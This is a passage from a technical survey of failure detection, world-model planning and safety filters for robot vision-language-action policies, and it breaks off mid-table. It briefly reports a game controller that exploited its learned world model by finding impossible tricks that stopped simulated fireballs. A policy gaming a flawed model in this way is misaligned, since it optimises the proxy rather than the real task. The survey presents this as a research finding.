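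Entropy doesn't solve this problem. If all the sampled chunks lead to the same wrong place, they fall into the same cells and the entropy is zero. A policy that replays a single demonstration, as He and colleagues' cup-grasping policy did, could behave this way. The distance alarm in their lookup table might still detect the strange image, but FIPER would not raise an alarm however unfamiliar the scene looked, because it also requires uncertain actions. Römer and colleagues didn't include the cloth task, so FIPER's 92% detection rate is little evidence of how well it detects such failures.

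Raising an alarm when either sign appears would cover more of these cases but cause many false alarms. Using this rule with the thresholds from its main results, FIPER detected every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. With more cautious constant thresholds, it detected 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successes.

Sentinel's vision-language model detected most of the cloth failures because it assesses progress on the task, not how certain the policy is. But it can only react to a mistake that is already visible, so its alarm comes late. That is acceptable when the robot has dropped a cloth in the wrong place, but not when it is about to let go of a full cup.

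## Do failure detectors keep working on new tasks and under new changes?

A failure detector that learns from successful rollouts of one task needs new rollouts for every other task. But a household robot may get an instruction that nobody has tried before. Researchers have therefore trained detectors on many tasks at once, usually with both successes and failures, and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data.

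The main difficulty is that a failure detector is also a learned model, so it can rely on a misleading cue just as a policy can. If a robot fails more often when something blocks its camera, a detector can do well just by detecting the blockage. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports 57 successes in 100 rollouts with normal images and 17 in 100 with a black rectangle covering part of the image. An alarm that sounded whenever the rectangle was present would flag 83 of the 126 failures and only 17 of the 74 successes, but it would be useless under any other change.

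Researchers usually summarise a detector by its *ROC-AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failures detected against the share of successes wrongly flagged at every alarm threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The rectangle alarm would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.71.

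*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) found a similar effect in 1,400 simulated rollouts under seven kinds of change. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% with new layouts to 77.5% with new camera viewpoints. A failure predictor given only an estimate of the kind of change, and nothing about the robot's behaviour, had a ROC-AUC of 0.67.

### SAFE and the policy's internal features

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) built a failure detector that uses the activity in a VLA's last layer, just before the network converts it into actions. When they plotted this activity for a VLA on LIBERO's long tasks, failing rollouts of different tasks fell in the same region. In one rollout, the activity entered that region after the robot dropped a pot. If failures of different tasks look alike inside the network, a detector trained on some tasks should work on others.

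The simpler version of SAFE passes the internal features $e_\tau$ at each step $\tau$ through a small network $g$, squeezes the result to between 0 and 1 with the function $\sigma$, and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Training raises the score at every step of failed rollouts and lowers it in successful ones. Each rollout needs only a success or failure label, not a record of when the mistake happened. A second version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a summary of earlier steps forward.

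On LIBERO, failed rollouts last longest, so a detector that only counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues compared all rollouts of a task at the step at which its shortest rollout ended.

In simulation, the simpler version of Gu and colleagues' failure detector had an average ROC-AUC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones, compared with 0.74 on unseen tasks for the best competing method. On a real arm with 13 tasks, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on the three held-out ones. Failures and successes were also hard to tell apart in the plots for the arm. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

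With one VLA on LIBERO, SAFE flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so those alarms must have depended on the scene or the instruction. An early warning that a task looks hard can be useful, but it doesn't show that SAFE would detect a mistake by the robot.

### ActProbe and the actions alone

Huang and colleagues argue that internal features mix the look of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small detector trained on them overfits to its training tasks. Their detector, ActProbe, uses two numbers from the policy's action chunks. The first is the overall size of the commands in the new chunk. The second is the mean squared difference between the new chunk and the previous one where they overlap, which is similar to Sentinel's consistency check but needs only one sampled chunk per prediction.

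These two numbers and the elapsed time go into an LSTM with 32 units. An encoding of the written instruction sets the LSTM's starting state. A small network combines the LSTM's output with the raw inputs, so the score can respond to both gradual drift and sudden jumps. ActProbe has about 24,000 trainable weights and takes about 3 milliseconds per prediction. It doesn't need access to the policy's internals, which closed models don't expose.

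Huang and colleagues compared detectors using only the first quarter of each rollout. On unseen tasks, ActProbe's average ROC-AUC was 0.738, against 0.648 for the simpler version of SAFE. On familiar tasks, ActProbe's lead was about 0.01. Both detectors' scores may be somewhat too high because a quarter of a failed rollout usually contains more steps than a quarter of a successful one. This difference could help both detectors identify failures, since ActProbe receives the elapsed time and SAFE's score grows with every step.

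ActProbe also depends on the instruction. On tasks that involved opening doors and drawers, replacing the instruction's encoding with one from an unrelated kind of task cut the ROC-AUC from 0.83 to 0.49. A version with no instruction reached 0.71. An instruction unlike any in the training data could therefore make the detector worse.

In a real-robot test, a humanoid tried to pick up a yellow pear and a milk carton, 12 times each. Huang and colleagues then replayed the recorded actions through detectors trained only in simulation. ActProbe classified 11 of the 24 trials correctly (6 with the pear and 5 with the carton), SAFE 5 (2 and 3), and a simplified version of Sentinel's consistency check 1 (0 and 1). ActProbe did best, but its result is still poor, because either always raising the alarm or never raising it would have been correct in at least 12 trials.

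### A blocked camera and a shaking one

Mahato and Ren tried to separate signs of failure from signs of the disturbance. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks and changed only the image it received, by adding a black rectangle, shifting it around (camera jitter) or altering its colours. Each altered rollout started from the same simulator state as an unaltered one, so later differences came from the policy's response to the changed image.

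They defined a *pre-failure window*. Let $\tau$ be the step at which a failed rollout first shows a wrong grasp, a dropped object or stalled progress, or the time limit if a program detects none of these. Step $t$ is in the window if

$$0 \le \tau - t \le 15$$

A logistic regression on the activity of one layer distinguished steps in the window from other steps with a ROC-AUC of 0.972. The comparison used only failed rollouts with the rectangle, so detecting the rectangle alone wouldn't have helped. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that a feature that tracks task progress might have helped. Checking whether small image shifts changed the policy's actions did no better than chance (0.496).

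Without retraining, the same regression reached 0.689 on camera jitter, so it had learned something beyond the rectangle, but much of its accuracy was specific to the rectangle. The colour change could not be used as a test because none of the 100 rollouts with it failed. That is odd, since 43 of 100 failed with normal images, and is a reason for caution about the other figures. The training and test rollouts also shared tasks, starting states and random seed, so 0.972 is weak evidence of performance on new rollouts.

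The regression also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout with normal images. Some may have been justified, since many of those rollouts failed. But the threshold allowed 5% of individual steps to exceed it. The rollouts lasted roughly 380 steps by Mahato and Ren's figures, so about 19 steps in each would have exceeded the threshold. Conformal prediction avoids this problem when it uses the highest score from each rollout.

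### Small random changes to the policy's weights

A failure detector with no training of its own can't learn to respond to one particular disturbance. Lee and Har describe such a method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. PFD makes small random changes to the weights of a trained VLA and treats disagreement between the resulting versions as a sign of missing training data. It substitutes for an ensemble and takes less compute.

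For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ inputs, altered version $k$ is

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A^{(k)}\left(B^{(k)}\right)^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the change, and $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are matrices of random numbers with only 64 columns each, so the changes take little memory. The program runs the original policy and four altered versions from the same starting noise. The score is the variance of their actions, averaged over the last five predictions. The robot executes only the original policy's actions.

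Lee and Har tested PFD with π0.5 on 6,000 rollouts from LIBERO-PRO, which moves or restyles objects and changes the surroundings. They set the thresholds using successful rollouts in unaltered scenes. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for each kind of change. Action sampling measures the variance among several action chunks from the unaltered policy. FIPER combines the entropy and random network distillation scores.

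| What changed | PFD | Action sampling | Entropy of sampled actions | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Surroundings | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Object appearance | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| All | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

PFD also had the highest balanced accuracy, 76%. It did worst when the items in the Object suite moved (0.64). The policy succeeded in only 21% of those rollouts, and the altered versions may still have produced the same memorised movement.

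Lee and Har tested the detectors on a real arm that had learned to pick up a green cup and was now given a black cup. Random network distillation did best, at 0.95, and PFD reached 0.86. An unfamiliar image may be a good sign of failure when there is only one task and one change, but it isn't across many kinds of change.

PFD needs no failures for training, but the size of the random changes, $\sigma$, still has to suit the policy. For π0.5, the best $\sigma$ was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 gave a ROC-AUC of 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har chose these values using rollouts that included failures.

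### Retests with other policies and stricter timing

Later comparisons don't confirm ActProbe's lead over SAFE. Zhu and colleagues retrained both on their altered OpenVLA rollouts, leaving out one task at a time. After 60 actions, ActProbe had a ROC-AUC of 0.813 and the simpler SAFE had 0.806. Their own detector, which combines action statistics, internal features and the estimated kind of change, reached 0.850. But it had trained on all seven kinds of change, so only the tasks were new to it.

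*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. An alarm counted only if it came no later than the mistake, which a Gemini model located in the video. The test also excluded thresholds that would flag more than 40% of successful runs. Random alarms would score at most 0.20 on this measure.

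When a whole skill, such as stacking, was missing from the training data, the LSTM version of SAFE scored 0.30 and ActProbe scored 0.14. On new tasks that used familiar skills, they scored 0.40 and 0.23. ActProbe may have scored lower because, like Sentinel's consistency check, it can miss a policy that is consistently wrong.

Podolinsky and colleagues also introduced VLA-TuG, which resembles SAFE but trains only on the part of each failed rollout before the mistake. It is meant to learn what leads to a failure instead of what a robot looks like after one. It scored 0.39 on new skills and 0.40 on new tasks, so the benefit appeared only under the larger shift.

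Another option is to include more kinds of change in the detector's training data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added rollouts with extra objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration of a SAFE-style detector. The area under the curve rose from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA in simulation and from 0.55 to 0.67 for a policy on a real arm. They calculated the area only from the thresholds they tried, so these values aren't comparable with the others. Some of the test changes also resembled the added ones, so the gains partly reflect better coverage of known disturbances.

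### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a good ROC-AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and fails in 50. A detector that catches 80% of failures flags 40 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 950 successes, it adds 95 false alarms, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of attempts that fail, $\text{TPR}$ the share of failures detected and $\text{FPR}$ the share of successes flagged,

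$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

If the robot failed in 500 of the 1,000 attempts, the same detector would be right in 400 of 450 alarms, or 89%. The ROC-AUC would be the same in both cases because it compares one failure with one success at a time. Test sets often contain far more failures than a useful robot would produce. Half the rollouts in Gu and colleagues' real-robot data were failures. At a 5% failure rate, the example detector could flag only about 4% of successes if half its alarms were to be correct.

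Repeated checks add more false alarms. At step 60, 12.5% of the runs that eventually succeeded had scores above the threshold of Zhu and colleagues' detector. But 51% of the successful runs had exceeded the threshold at least once by then, and a robot that stops at the first alarm would have interrupted all of those.

Thresholds also transfer poorly to new tasks. In Podolinsky and colleagues' 14 test runs, one common conformal method met its false alarm target on familiar tasks in 57% to 71% of runs. Some misses are expected, because the method's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. On unseen tasks, it met the target in at most 21% of runs. Their own procedure looks for a threshold that meets targets for both false alarms and early detection with 90% confidence. It found no such threshold, and so gave none, in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. The thresholds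 it did give met the false alarm target on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of the remaining runs.

### Choosing a detector

The detectors differ in the access they need and in how far their tests went beyond the training data.

| Detector | What it needs | Added cost per prediction | Evidence of early warning | New conditions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | internal features, failed rollouts | under 1 ms | some alarms before a person would step in | new tasks |
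| ActProbe | actions, instruction, failed rollouts | about 3 ms | ROC-AUC of 0.74 in the first quarter | new tasks, another policy, a real robot |
| Mahato and Ren's regression | internal features, failed rollouts | not reported | separates the 15 steps before failure | a new image disturbance |
| PFD | access to the weights | four extra runs of the policy | alarms on average 56% of the way through | new positions, surroundings and objects |
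| VLA-Scope | internal features, actions, failed rollouts | about 0.9 ms after 60 actions | ROC-AUC of 0.85 after 60 of up to 220 actions | new tasks, familiar kinds of change |
| VLA-TuG | internal features, failed rollouts with the time of the mistake | 0.12 ms | counts only alarms before or at the mistake | new tasks and skills |

Computing time rules out few of these detectors. PFD takes the most computation, but using one altered version instead of four lowered its ROC-AUC only from 0.866 to 0.852. Access to the policy's internals is a greater constraint, since every detector except ActProbe needs it.

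Engineers who have no failed rollouts can combine two simpler signals. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if the last-layer features lie far from the training data or if successive action chunks keep disagreeing. In tests on real robots, the detectors were scored by the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are real) against recall (the share of failures detected). With the policy X-VLA, chunk disagreement scored 0.97 on a task with cups, but feature distance scored only 0.78. On a task with a drawer, feature distance scored 0.90 and chunk disagreement 0.83. The combination scored 0.93 on the cup task and 0.91 on the drawer task, so it was safer than either signal alone when the better one wasn't known in advance.

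## What goes wrong when a policy plans with a learned model of the world?

A world model lets a policy reject a bad action before the robot moves, whereas a failure detector reacts to what the policy is already doing. But the model's predictions can be badly wrong outside its training data, and a policy that searches for the action with the best predicted result tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates.

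Many world models work in a latent space, a compressed representation of the scene. An encoder network first turns the camera images $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, which may be a list of a thousand or so numbers. A second network, $f$, predicts the next latent state for a proposed action, and the program feeds each prediction back in to look further ahead:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+2} = f(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \qquad \dots$$

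A third network scores the predicted states, for example by estimating whether the cup is still upright. The program does this for many action sequences and chooses the best-scoring one. The robot executes the first part of that sequence, and the program plans again from new images. Only $z_t$ comes from the cameras, and each later state is predicted from the one before it, so errors can compound here too.

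The planner in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) looks 32 steps ahead and replans every 16. It tries random action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, tries variations on those, and repeats. Engineers can also do the search in advance by training a policy on predicted rollouts until it reliably scores well in them.

### A controller trained in an imagined game

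Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a video game based on Doom. In the real game, monsters shoot fireballs from the far side of a room and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

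Ha and Schmidhuber trained the learned copy of the game on recordings of a player that moved at random. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. Another used those numbers, the action and a memory of earlier frames to predict whether the player would die and a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers. They then adjusted the controller's 1,088 weights to make it survive as long as possible in the copy, and tested it in the real game. A *temperature* setting controlled how random the copy was.

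| Temperature | Average score in the learned copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly in the copy, but in the real game it scored slightly below the average of 210 for a player moving at random. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that the controller had found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, or made a fireball disappear as it formed, which don't work in the real game.

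The result at a temperature of 0.10 has a simpler explanation. The monsters in that copy never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller had no danger to learn about and nothing to exploit. A world model can therefore mislead a policy by leaving out a hazard as well as by including a false way to escape one.

More randomness made the tricks less dependable, so the controller had to learn to dodge, but too much made the copy too hard to learn from. Scores in the copy don't reveal the best setting, because they fall steadily as the temperature rises. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it by playing the real game many times, which is harder with a robot that breaks things when it fails.

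### Why searching makes the errors worse

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 action sequences that are all equally good, and the model's estimate of each is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The sequence with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 points better than it is, on average, compared with about 1.5 points if there were only ten sequences. A more thorough search therefore makes the planner overestimate its chosen sequence by more, even if the model is right on average.

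The errors are also hard to spot, because a generative world model produces states that resemble its training data. Researchers call a plausible but false prediction a *hallucination*. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds. The encoder may misrepresent the scene before prediction starts. One model, for example, reconstructed an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. The proposed action may also have little effect on the prediction, so every plan seems to lead to nearly the same future. Finally, the model may introduce an impossible event partway through a prediction, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

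The third kind is especially dangerous when the model predicts an impossible escape from danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The model's training data contained no examples of the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted a path into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A planner that relied on this prediction would treat driving into the forbidden area as safe.

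### Filters that override unsafe actions

The car example comes from work on *latent safety filters*. Such a filter leaves the task to another policy and steps in only when that policy's proposed action would lead to failure. It needs a network $\ell(z)$, called the margin, that is negative for states where something has gone wrong, such as a spilled cup. From this, engineers train a value function inside the world model:

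$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_{a} V(\hat z_{t+1})\right\}$$

Because $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, the second term dominates. This term is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the safest actions give margins of 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.9 over four steps. The value is about −0.2 because the cup spills at the third step, even though the margins add up to a positive number. If the model misses the spill and predicts a jump from 0.3 to 0.9, the value becomes about 0.3 and the filter allows the action.

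While the robot works, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest predicted value. Because the filter searches for good predictions, as a planner does, it may choose an action that the model wrongly predicts will escape danger.

Seo and colleagues address this with UNISafe, which treats high epistemic uncertainty as a kind of failure. An ensemble of $K$ networks predicts the next latent state, each as a probability distribution $\hat f_k$, and the uncertainty is

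$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\hat f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(\hat f_k)$$

where $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms cancel, so ordinary randomness doesn't count as missing knowledge. UNISafe then replaces the margin with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\right\}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\epsilon$ is a threshold calibrated on familiar rollouts using conformal prediction. With $\kappa = 1$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $u = 1.5$, the margin of a state that looks safe drops from 0.9 to −0.5. Because the value function keeps the lowest margin along the trajectory, the filter also avoids states that would later force the robot to do something unfamiliar.

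The ensemble has to judge the state and the action together, because hallucinated states resemble the training data and can look normal on their own. In a test with the car where the data contained no failures, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states, while a version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar recognised 56%. Setting the threshold 0.3 too high reduced UNISafe's rate from 95% to 43%.

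In a harder simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives percentages from 1,000 starting positions. The last column shows how much the filter intervened.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
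| UNISafe, counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

In simulation, UNISafe failed in a fifth of attempts, a third less often than a filter that covered only known failures. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked over a Jenga tower on a real robot arm, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the other filter did.

### Is uncertainty high where the model is wrong?

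UNISafe works only if the ensemble disagrees when the world model is wrong. There is some evidence that such signals are informative. Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals that need no extra training. One converts a predicted latent state $\hat z$ into an image, encodes the image again, and measures the change:

$$u_r = \left\|\hat z - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\right\|$$

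The second signal measures how much a prediction shifts during the last denoising steps, and the third measures how much predictions vary with the random starting noise. After adjusting for the amount of movement in the scene, each signal had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error on 9,000 held-out video sequences.

These sequences came from the training tasks and used recorded actions, so the test doesn't show how the signals behave when a planner searches for actions that score well. Pooling 200 tasks may also make the correlation look stronger than it would be within a single task, because some tasks are harder to predict than others.

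In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the case that matters more for planning, where a trained policy chooses actions inside the world model. They let the policy act for 50 steps on four simulated tasks, including one with a walking robot. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones. Some rollouts began in the states where the members of a five-member ensemble disagreed most.

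In those rollouts, the disagreement between ensemble members started high but quickly fell to normal levels, while the real error kept growing. The predicted states seemed to drift back towards situations common in the training data, whether or not the robot would have ended up there. Once the predictions resembled the training data, the ensemble members agreed again. The model also consistently overestimated the reward, probably because the policy was doing well in most of those common situations.

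The drift is visible mainly in plots, and Berger and colleagues describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. But the mismatch between uncertainty and error was measured directly, in the same type of world model that UNISafe uses. UNISafe is partly protected because its value function keeps the lowest margin, so it registers a brief rise in uncertainty at the start. In rollouts that began in familiar states, however, the error grew without that rise, so the filter would have nothing to detect.

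Even a single prediction can be wrong without the ensemble members disagreeing. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone to the simulated car's map, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. As with the heavier cup that looked identical, the images and steering commands still looked normal, so the ensemble members all made the same outdated prediction. UNISafe's uncertainty score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

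### Using the errors the robot has already seen

A robot can detect such a change by comparing each prediction with what happens next. Cao and Bansal measure the gap between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the new images:

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$$

Their filter then judges the next action by the worst state within a distance $q$ of the prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z)$$

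$q$ grows with recent prediction errors, up to a fixed limit, and the filter rarely intervenes when $q$ is small. In the main simulated test, the target was for errors to exceed $q$ in 20% of steps. Each error above $q$ lowered the share of errors permitted to exceed it by 4 percentage points, which increased $q$, and each error below $q$ raised that share by 1 point. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

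Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed successful and failed attempts with each filter, for 480 runs in total. When the images reached the world model ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, their filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best competing filter. The delayed images still looked normal, and the ensemble score stayed below its threshold in the run they show.

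The method needs about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, which is fast enough for an arm that receives 15 commands per second. A more basic limit is that it must observe an error before it can respond. It partly compensates by starting each rollout with $q$ at its maximum. The method works when a small error comes before a large one, as with a car that has just begun to slide, but it helps much less when the spill is the first observable error.

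### Preparing for bad luck

Sometimes the model is right that several outcomes are possible, and the filter goes wrong by averaging them. A robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate can't see how oily the spatula is, so the same tilt may serve the egg or flip it over. UNISafe deliberately ignores this kind of uncertainty. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, introduce a method called LUCID that plans for the worst plausible outcome:

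$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \min_{f^d \in \mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_{z' \sim f^d(\cdot \mid z,a)}\left[V(z')\right]\right\}$$

A second network changes the world model's prediction to make the outcome as unsafe as possible, while the safety policy learns to choose actions that remain safe despite these changes. The set $\mathcal F$ limits the changes by requiring the altered prediction to stay statistically close to the original and the resulting state to look like the training data. Conformal prediction determines both limits.

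On a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed at random, LUCID had a failure rate of 3.8%, compared with 11.4% for a filter that used average outcomes. In safety-filtering tests with the egg, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

Seo and Bajcsy also used the method to choose among actions proposed by π0.5. The policy generated eight action chunks, the world model predicted a bad but plausible outcome for each, and the robot executed the chunk whose predicted outcome was best. Success rose from 35% to 70%, whereas choosing by ordinary predictions didn't help. With 20 trials per method, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in 18. Choosing from eight proposals by a trained policy should leave less room for exploiting the world model's errors than searching freely over thousands of action sequences.

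LUCID can only prepare for outcomes that the world model has learned to represent. If no training rollout included an oily spatula or anything with the same effect, no permitted change to the prediction would produce a sliding egg.

### What caution costs

The limits on $\mathcal F$ matter because a filter that may predict anything can always predict a disaster. Seo and Bajcsy tested this with a simulated arm that tilted one block to slide another onto a third. They ran the test with varying weight and friction, and again with fixed physics. The table gives percentages for one task policy.

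| Filter | Varied physics: success | Varied physics: failure | Fixed physics: success | Fixed physics: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 54 | 43 | 56 |
| Average outcomes | 45 | 54 | 60 | 39 |
| LUCID | 73 | 19 | 81 | 18 |
| LUCID without the check that states look familiar | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Without the familiarity check, the filter predicted failures that couldn't happen, and the robot never completed the task. The robot avoided failure in every attempt with fixed physics, but it still failed in 43% of attempts when the physics varied. This may be because a filter that predicts failure for every action provides no good basis for choosing between them.

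Smaller miscalibrations also cause many errors. When a simulated car was pushed sideways at random, doubling the permitted change raised the share of safe states that LUCID wrongly classified as unsafe from 2% to 73%. Halving the permitted change raised the share of unsafe states that LUCID missed from 7% to 27%.

UNISafe also became too cautious in Cao and Bansal's simulated test, where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the timing or the camera images no longer matched the world model's training, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters. But it often classified the scene as unfamiliar and overrode the task policy so many times that the arm stalled. An override can cause stalling by moving the arm to a position from which the task policy never learned to continue.

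Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished attempt is better than a failure, because a robot that stops can try again but can't undo a failure such as breaking a vase. That is reasonable, but stopping to avoid failures can also prevent many successes. In the block-pulling test, the version of UNISafe that counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty failed 2 percentage points less often than the standard version and succeeded 18 points less often. It lost about nine successes for each failure it avoided, and with 1,000 attempts per version, the 2-point difference in failures could easily be chance.

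### Correcting the model instead of avoiding the unknown

A filter that avoids everything unfamiliar also prevents the robot from learning about it. *MEND* (2026) treats hallucination as concentrated in particular patches of the predicted scene, and describes two alternatives to filtering. A program can move those patches towards valid states and leave the others unchanged, or save the faulty predictions for further training.

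Hansen and Wang used their warning signals to collect new data. Their program predicted the results of several action sequences and executed the one with the highest hallucination score, so the data covered situations that the model handled badly. They tried this on ten tasks outside the model's original training data, with 50 rollouts per task. Planning with the retrained model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.276 for a model without the new data and 0.362 for one trained with data from an expert policy. This exploration is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would have to deliberately take the actions whose results the model is likely to predict worst.

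Better predictions didn't always lead to better plans. Retraining the model on random movements greatly improved its predicted images, but the planning score was only 0.228, lower than with no new data. Each score comes from only 30 episodes, so the drop may be chance. Random movements may also rarely reach the states a planner tries to reach, which would leave the model unreliable there.

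## How can a policy get back to familiar ground or hand over safely?

A robot that detects a problem during a task can respond in four ways. It can return to a state like those in its training data, adjust its next action and carry on, switch to a fallback such as stopping, or ask a person for help. Each response is possible only under certain conditions.

| Response | Example with the cup | What it requires |
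|---|---|---|
| Return to a familiar state | lift the gripper back above the table and try again | a familiar state within reach, and no damage that the robot can't undo |
| Adjust the next action | move the grasp a centimetre to the right | a model that is still accurate in the present state |
| Switch to a fallback | hold still, or put the cup down | a controller that is safe to start from here |
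| Ask a person | "Which cup do you mean?" | somebody who can answer, and a safe way to wait |

### When stopping is safe

A robot arm at rest above an empty table can stay stopped for as long as necessary, but cutting the power to an arm holding a pan of hot oil may make it drop the pan. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes three kinds of stop from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Category 1 slows the machine under control and then cuts the power, while category 2 does the same but leaves the power on. Only category 2 lets the arm keep holding the pan up, and it requires working motors and sensors. Even with the power on, a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

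A humanoid robot needs skill to stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats the emergency stop as a separate policy that brings the robot to a stable pose, and examines which states that policy can start from without a fall or collision. Even an accurate alarm comes too late if the robot has already left those states.

Engineers often have a robot try fallbacks in order. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) start with the least disruptive, so the robot pauses, then makes a small movement, and finally resets to a state from which earlier attempts succeeded. A pause is enough if somebody's hand was passing in front of the camera, but it doesn't help if a cup has fallen over. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) starts with braking, followed by backing up a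 short distance, replanning, and asking a person to steer the robot remotely. It also recommends reporting how often the robot uses each fallback, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful.

Stopping safely doesn't complete the task. Once the pan is on the counter, the danger is over, but the policy may never have been trained with a pan there and may be unable to continue. The methods below are meant to return the robot to a state from which its policy can work.

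### Moving the gripper towards the demonstrations

An early method comes from Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*. Its main difficulty is working out which movement would make the camera image more familiar. They trained an encoder $E$ that turns an image $s$ into a point in three-dimensional space, in such a way that moving the gripper by $a$ moves the point by the same amount:

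$$E(s') = E(s) + a$$

where $s'$ is the image after the movement. The training data were 1,741 steps in which the arm moved around freely. A second network used 120 demonstrations of the task to learn a density $\rho$, which is high at points where the demonstrators' gripper often was, given the first image of the attempt and whether the gripper is open. Because directions in this space are also directions for the gripper, the recovery action simply follows the slope of the density uphill:

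$$\pi_R(s) = \eta\,\nabla\rho(E(s)), \qquad \tilde\pi(s) = \bar\rho\,\pi(s) + (1-\bar\rho)\,\pi_R(s)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, $\pi$ is the ordinary cloned policy, and $\bar\rho$ is the density rescaled to between 0 and 1. The cloned policy supplies nine tenths of the movement when $\bar\rho$ is 0.9, but the recovery action dominates when $\bar\rho$ falls to 0.1.

In the main test, a real robot had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one, with 20 attempts per condition. The table shows success rates in per cent.

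| Test | Cloned policy | With recovery |
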